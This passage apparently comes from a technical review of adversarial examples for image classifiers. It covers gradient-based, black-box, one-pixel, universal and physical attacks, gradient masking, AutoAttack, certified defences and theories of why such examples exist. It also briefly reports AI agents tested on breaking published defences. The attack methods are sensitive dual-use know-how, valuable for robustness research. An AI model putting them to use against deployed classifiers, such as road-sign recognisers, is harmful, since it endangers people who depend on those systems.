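‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, so f measures how far the highest logit among the other classes is above the target class's logit. The value of f stops falling once the target class's logit is κ above all the others. The attacker sets κ to zero for the smallest perturbation and higher for a more confident mistake.

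They chose f by experiment from seven candidates. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed worst because its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows enormously on the way to the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, so the search moves quickly towards the target class and does little to limit the distance from the original image.

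The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. It tries 20 values of c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. It then rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels and, if the rounding weakens the attack, changes pixels one at a time to restore it.

Two variants cover the other norms. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. The L∞ version penalises only changes above a threshold, which it lowers by a tenth whenever all the changes fall below it.

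All three versions succeeded on every image tested, with or without the defence. The table shows the average perturbation size for a randomly chosen target class.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels changed) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

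Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled, but the perturbations are still very small. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than three of 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on the L2 distance, although it made JSMA fail increasingly often.

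The attack was also much stronger than its predecessors on undefended networks. DeepFool, a 2015 attack, treats the network as linear around the image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed an average L2 distance of 0.85, while the new attack needed 0.17 when aimed at the easiest wrong class. On ImageNet, FGSM made the network predict a randomly chosen target class for 2% of images, while the new L∞ attack succeeded for all of them and needed to change only the lowest bit of each pixel.

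Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the defended network's gradient. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network with increasing values of κ and tested them on the distilled one. All of them transferred at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough for nearly all to transfer between two ordinary networks. They recommended testing any proposed defence with both a strong direct attack and confident examples made for an undefended model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner also got past ten methods that try to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly.

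### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from what a defence should guarantee. They wanted the parameters θ that solve

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of permitted perturbations, L is the loss and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, no permitted perturbation does much harm, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

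FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, in one step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π returns any pixel that has changed by more than the budget ε to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, ε was 8/255, and the attack altered each training image in seven steps of 2/255. The network trained only on the altered images.

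The guarantee holds only if PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they accepted that such attacks might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

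Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks could learn the ordinary task, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Robust classification needs a larger network because a whole box around each image must be on the correct side of the boundary, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

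The table shows the accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The last two rows use adversarial examples made for other networks of the same design.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's objective, 30 steps | 46.8 |
| PGD, 7 steps, made for a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2 |
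| PGD, 7 steps, made for an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0 |

With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on clean images, about eight points more than the defended version. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the defended network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote that secure networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack theirs.

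The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, lists the model at 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks. But the training takes a lot of computation, which grows with the number of PGD steps. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, says the training protects mainly against the kind of attack it uses.

### Attacks without gradients

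In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed how to train a substitute model with very little data. They began with 150 handwritten digits, used the target model to label them, and trained a substitute on those labels. They then changed each image in the direction in which the substitute's output changed fastest, used the target to label the new images, and retrained the substitute. Each round added inputs that revealed more about the target's decision boundaries. The target, a network hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples they made by applying FGSM to the substitute. Carlini and Wagner cite this line of work as a reason to treat white-box attacks as realistic.

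Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no substitute. It estimates the gradient from the target's scores, one input value at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only value i and h is a small number. The function f is Carlini and Wagner's, with logarithms of the probabilities in place of the logits, which a black-box attacker cannot see. Each value takes two queries. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single full gradient would take more than half a million. ZOO therefore updates a few values at a time, favours those that matter most, and begins with a coarse perturbation that it later refines. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it succeeded almost as often as the white-box attack.

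The one-pixel attack, which Jiawei Su and colleagues also published in 2017, uses differential evolution, a search that improves a population of candidate solutions without estimating a gradient. Each of 400 candidates consists of five numbers: the position of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. To produce a new candidate, the search takes an existing one and adds half the difference between two others. The new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the model closer to the wrong answer. Changing one pixel made the model mislabel about 68% of CIFAR-10 images and about 16% of ImageNet images. The perturbation is minimal in L0, but it can be as large as possible in L∞ because the pixel may change by any amount. Researchers later tried ZOO and the one-pixel attack on gene expression profiles, where one pixel corresponds to one gene.

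### One perturbation for many images, and attacks on real objects

All of these attacks search for a new perturbation for each image. In 2016, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a single perturbation that works on most images. They went through a set of images and, wherever the current perturbation failed, used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would make it succeed. One such perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, and it altered the answer of VGG-19, a widely used network, on 78% of ImageNet images that were not used to build it.

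Adversarial examples can also be physical objects filmed by a camera. In 2017, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. The stickers were easy to see, but drivers are used to graffiti on signs.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Distillation had masked the gradient by accident, and many later defences did the same. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described three ways this happens. A defence may contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding or compressing the image. It may be randomised, so the gradient for one run is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows too large to be useful.

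They had a remedy for each. When a step has no useful gradient, the attacker uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step forwards but computes the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced it. For example, a compressed picture looks much like the original, so the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the compression step did nothing. Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Against long computations, the attacker can use a change of variables to replace the troublesome part.

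Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count eight defences broken in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. Adversarial training with PGD was not among them. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a masked gradient, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or a black-box attack beating a white-box one. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show neither sign, since 20-step PGD lowered accuracy more than one-step FGSM, and white-box attacks lowered it more than transferred black-box attacks.

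Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, but often did so badly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. They found that each defence needed its own attack, aimed at its weakest part and kept as simple as possible.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output jumps at countless points and its gradient is of little use to an attacker. RobustBench lists one version with 79.28% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 18.50% under its standard attacks, with perturbations of about 8/255. Thirty runs of a gradient-free random search and one more gradient attack reduced the accuracy under attack to 7.40%. A different version had 0.16%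 accuracy in an adaptive evaluation.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues report that later work has shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. To test whether language models could also break defences, they collected 51 working implementations from more than 600,000 papers and gave AI agents the papers and the code. The best agent in March 2025 had a success rate of 21%. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 75% on 24 simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% on the real code. These models are now long out of date, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

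### AutoAttack and a common ranking

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a strong minimum test for defences, which is useful because few reviewers can build a new attack for every defence they read about. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning, so researchers can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

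Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference of logits ratio,

−( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot hide its gradient in the way a distilled network does. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, alters randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's scores, so masking the gradient does not stop it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of testing methods, Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than fifty defended models and found that many of the published figures were more than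 ten points too high.

RobustBench ranks defences by these tests. Its rules exclude models that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because such defences often only make gradient attacks harder. Defences with a mathematical proof are exempt. Of the 98 defended models in its main CIFAR-10 ranking, four classify fewer than 2% of attacked images correctly. One of them, published at a leading conference in 2020, classifies 93.79% of clean images correctly and 0.26% of attacked ones. An undefended network scores 94.78% and 0%.

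AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to adversarially trained networks. Wherever an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the operator replaces it with that average, which blocks small variations. Adding it to the best CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operator also blocks the gradient, and an attack with BPDA reduces accuracy to 73.10%, slightly lower than the network's accuracy without the operator.

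### Proofs of robustness

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Certified defences instead prove, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists one such network, from 2020. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

Randomised smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, works with networks of any size. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent class, and p_B an upper limit on that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

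R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a large majority cannot disappear. With σ = 0.25, a majority of 90% to 10% gives R = 0.32, and one of 99% to 1% gives R = 0.58. The probabilities come from a sample, typically of 100,000 copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

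On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 budget of 0.5, using a network that classified 67% of clean images correctly. That budget is small, since an L∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6, twelve times as large.

More training data helps certified defences too. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that smoothing kept improving as artificial CIFAR-10 images were added to the training set. The gains for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than their input does, eventually faded unless the networks also grew.

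### Image robustness in 2026

The table shows the best entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking from selected years, at ε = 8/255.

| Year | Main ingredient | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | a larger network and extra images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2023 | 50 million artificial images | 93.27 | 71.07 |
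| 2024 | 300 million artificial images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed their network first, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no entry newer than 2024 in any RobustBench ranking. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leading model scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack at the same budget.

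For ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, Bunzel gives the top model a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%. The robust accuracy may be too high, because the model uses the MeanSparse operator and Bunzel's figure comes from AutoAttack alone. Bunzel also compared defended networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same design. On clean images, the defended networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

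Newer defences still face the problem of masked gradients. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image and then smooth it with an edge-preserving filter. For a small adversarially trained network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.44% to 86.32%. When the attack averaged over the noise, accuracy was 62.36%. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from disrupting the attack, but about four points remained.

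### What more data and computing power can buy

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3 points in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of about 13. Large models also tend to have more training data, so these trends do not fully separate the two effects. The choice of data also mattered. DINOv2-G, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. The attacks were visible changes, such as coloured masks and artistic styles, chosen without reference to the model, so the results provide little evidence about small perturbations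 computed from a gradient.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied exactly those perturbations. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted the loss under attack with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Versions of the formula also account for the quality of the artificial images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. Even with unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. By their estimate, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹.

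Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling might come from the images rather than the networks. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. The people were on average 25% less accurate than on the same images before the attack. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the four had recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

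These images do not keep their true class, so they are not adversarial examples, although the benchmark counts them as errors. The study was small and its raters were not independent, but it shows that a budget of 8/255 is not always safe for 32-by-32-pixel images. Assuming people would recognise every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the estimate for people to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

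## Competing explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Even the best-defended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, and researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how tiny changes across an input can add up to a large change in a model's output, but not why training produces models with this weakness or whether better training could prevent it. Later explanations attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space, a shortage of training data, patterns in the data, or the way networks store information.

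### Rare errors that are always close

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres". The model must classify points in 500-dimensional space by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. An attacker who moves a point along its own sphere can never change its true class.

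They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones. A PGD attack that stayed on the sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were on average 0.18 away from the attack's random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

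The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one draws the equator. A model's errors are farthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so comes close to nearly every other point. For any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

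Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

With 500 dimensions, this distance limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles the limit. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to it.

Their own test on MNIST is the best argument against extending the result to real images. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but is at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors at 1.3. Geometry would allow a network about five times as robust, so something else must account for the difference. Robust classification is also possible on the spheres themselves. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned them perfectly from 50 million points, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*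 (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that geometry is probably not the whole explanation, because real images do not cover a sphere evenly.

### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a model can have enough training data to be accurate but far too little to be robust. In their main example, the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres, θ and −θ, with a lot of noise in each of d features. A single training example is enough to get an error rate below 1%, by using that example's values as the classifier's weights.

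Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a value of 1 or −1 at the centre of the class and noise with a standard deviation of 5. If the classifier takes its weights from a single training example, they are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4 where the signal is 1. On a new example, the errors in the weights largely cancel. The correct class gets an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. But an attacker can shift every feature by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, in the direction opposite to its weight. This lowers the score by about 10,200 and makes the classifier wrong about half the time. If the weights are the average of 100 training examples, the same shift lowers the score by only 2,500.

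The number of examples needed for robustness generally grows roughly with ε²√d, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. Data with only two possible values are an exception. If every feature is 1 or −1, rounding each altered value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. A similar rounding step made networks more robust on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

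Their experiments fit the theory. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. On a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

The extra data need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. One depends on accuracy, and the other depends only on whether the model's answer stays the same, so the model can learn to reduce the second part without labels. Many of the later robustness records on CIFAR-10 came from training with unlabelled or artificial images.

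However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some simple settings, more training data widens the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models in accuracy on unaltered inputs. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, who were concerned with accuracy under attack. A more serious difficulty for their explanation is that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a ceiling on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that more data would not raise.

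### Accuracy against robustness

More data cannot help if the most accurate classifier is fragile. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a task where this is true. One feature matches the correct label, 1 or −1, in 95% of cases. Many other features each have a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small, so each is nearly worthless on its own.

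With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one points to the correct class only 51% of the time, but their average does 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses their average, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of δ without an attack has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this task, so a classifier that is normally 99% accurate is at most 19% accurate under attack.

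This could explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. But when Tsipras and colleagues used only a small part of the MNIST training set, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, probably because the altered digits served as extra training examples.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* objects that the attack in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples, because it can change which class is most probable. The objection is even stronger with 10,000 weak features. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the other class by about 65 million to one, while the strong feature favours the original class by only 19 to one, so based on these odds alone, the classifier is right to change its answer.

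The second objection is about real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images from different classes in standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and looks for the cause in training methods.

### Fragile features that predict the right answer

Most of the same team then proposed that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of 1 or −1 and E for the average over the data, a feature is

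- useful if E[y·f(x)] > 0;
- robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget.

A feature is "non-robust" if it helps the model with ordinary inputs but an attacker can alter it to mislead the model. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves accuracy, including features people can't see.

Their central experiment on CIFAR-10 had six steps:

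1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier predict the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, it still shows the original object, so the label looks wrong.
5. Train a new classifier on these images and labels only.
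6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier was right far more often than the 10% expected by chance. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

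The fixed rule is the stricter test. If it relabels dogs as horses, a classifier that learns what a dog looks like will call real dogs horses. A classifier that labels real images correctly must have learned from the perturbations instead, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images instead, a classifier trained on them had almost no robustness.

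The explanation also accounts for transferability, because models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

### The replies in Distill

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. Two of the commentators had replicated the central experiment, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) mentions no failed replications.

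Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that could use only provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the images with random targets. With the fixed rule it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. Leakage could thus account for part of the 63.3%, but there is no sign that it contributed to the 43.7%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet.)

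The perturbations may not be necessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace argues that a trained model's wrong labels reveal what it has learned, so the new network partly copies the old one. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the new network could not generalise unless the features it picked up were useful.

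*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave the strongest reply, by constructing adversarial examples that contain nothing useful to learn. Nakkiran made perturbations that fool one network while ten others still give the correct answer. They worked on 98.6% of images but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier got 2.5% of normal test images right, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

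Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise without any fragile features in the data. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. One network fitted 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including those with wrong labels. Its predictions changed on nearly all test images when the pixels were altered by 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

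Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist. They say they meant only to show that fixing the bugs will not be enough, not to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features are still useful when networks learn without labels. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without them, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that natural images gave with every method, while non-robust features gave as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This does not undermine the finding of Ilyas and colleagues,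 who studied classifiers trained with labels.

### Features that share neurons

Fragile features may also result from how networks store information. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the layer's space of values. When features outnumber dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement, called superposition, does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features in a combination that never occurs naturally.

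Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the superposition explanation on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's values into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage. Nobody can change superposition directly in a real network, so how much it contributes to adversarial vulnerability is unknown.

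Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class and the class with the largest total is correct, so they could check whether an attack had changed the true class. When the network had to compress the classes into fewer dimensions, PGD attacks closely followed the direction their theory predicts. When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

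The same theory explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Correlations between inputs push different networks towards the same arrangement of features. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled a second network 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when the correlations extended across all classes.

The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when a network passed its ten classes through a layer of two units, but 0.16 with ten units. The narrow layer also reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the effect was strongest in networks too inaccurate for practical use. However, strong weight decay raised the correlation without a narrow layer. Stevinson and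 colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when the true class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that they could replace the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to separate the training classes but doesn't force it to use all the available evidence.

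Defences can make networks more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. If a perturbation within the size limit turns a 3 into an 8, a network trained to give the same answer for every perturbation within that limit will still answer 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) treats resisting small perturbations and responding to changes in the correct label as a basic trade-off. Some cell-type classifiers are also insensitive to large changes in their input, even without adversarial training.

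### Do adversarial images sway people?

If attacks exploit real patterns in images, they might affect people too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this by very briefly showing people adversarial examples that fooled many models. The perturbations influenced which class people chose.

Other researchers asked whether people can guess the wrong label a machine gives an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they often can, for images ranging from television static to photographs of objects. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that agreement between people and machines depended on which images and answer choices the experimenters offered, and fell to near chance when these factors were controlled.

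In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that perturbations designed to fool networks bias people's choices in the same direction. They attribute this effect to statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and networks. The effect is small. According to the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, perturbations of magnitude 2 shifted people's choices by about 2 to 3% from chance, and larger ones had a stronger effect. The finding fits the view that some perturbations contain real patterns, but it does not explain why these patterns influence networks so much more than people.

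### What the explanations predict for numerical data

Most of these explanations apply to measurements as well as images. The table lists what each implies for a classifier with many numerical inputs and few training samples.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | at a given error rate, errors lie closer as more inputs vary independently | equal fragility when the data vary in only a few directions |
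| Too little data | high accuracy under attack on training samples, low on new ones; more samples help | no gain in robustness from many more samples |
| Accuracy against robustness | the model pools many weak inputs; removing them costs accuracy but adds robustness | an equally accurate model that is much more robust |
| Fragile features | adversarial examples transfer, and a new model can learn from relabelled ones | relabelled examples teach a new model nothing |
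| Superposition | fragility grows as the model compresses more features into fewer dimensions | equal fragility in models that compress nothing |
| Excessive invariance | some changes of true class leave the answer the same | the answer follows every such change |

The first five explanations predict that small, well-chosen changes will cause the model to make errors, so a successful attack is not enough to determine which is right. Experiments that vary the number of samples, the number of inputs or the type of model are more informative. A linear classifier applied directly to the inputs is a useful comparison because it has no hidden layer in which features could share neurons. If it is as vulnerable to these changes as a deep network trained on the same data, superposition cannot be the main cause.

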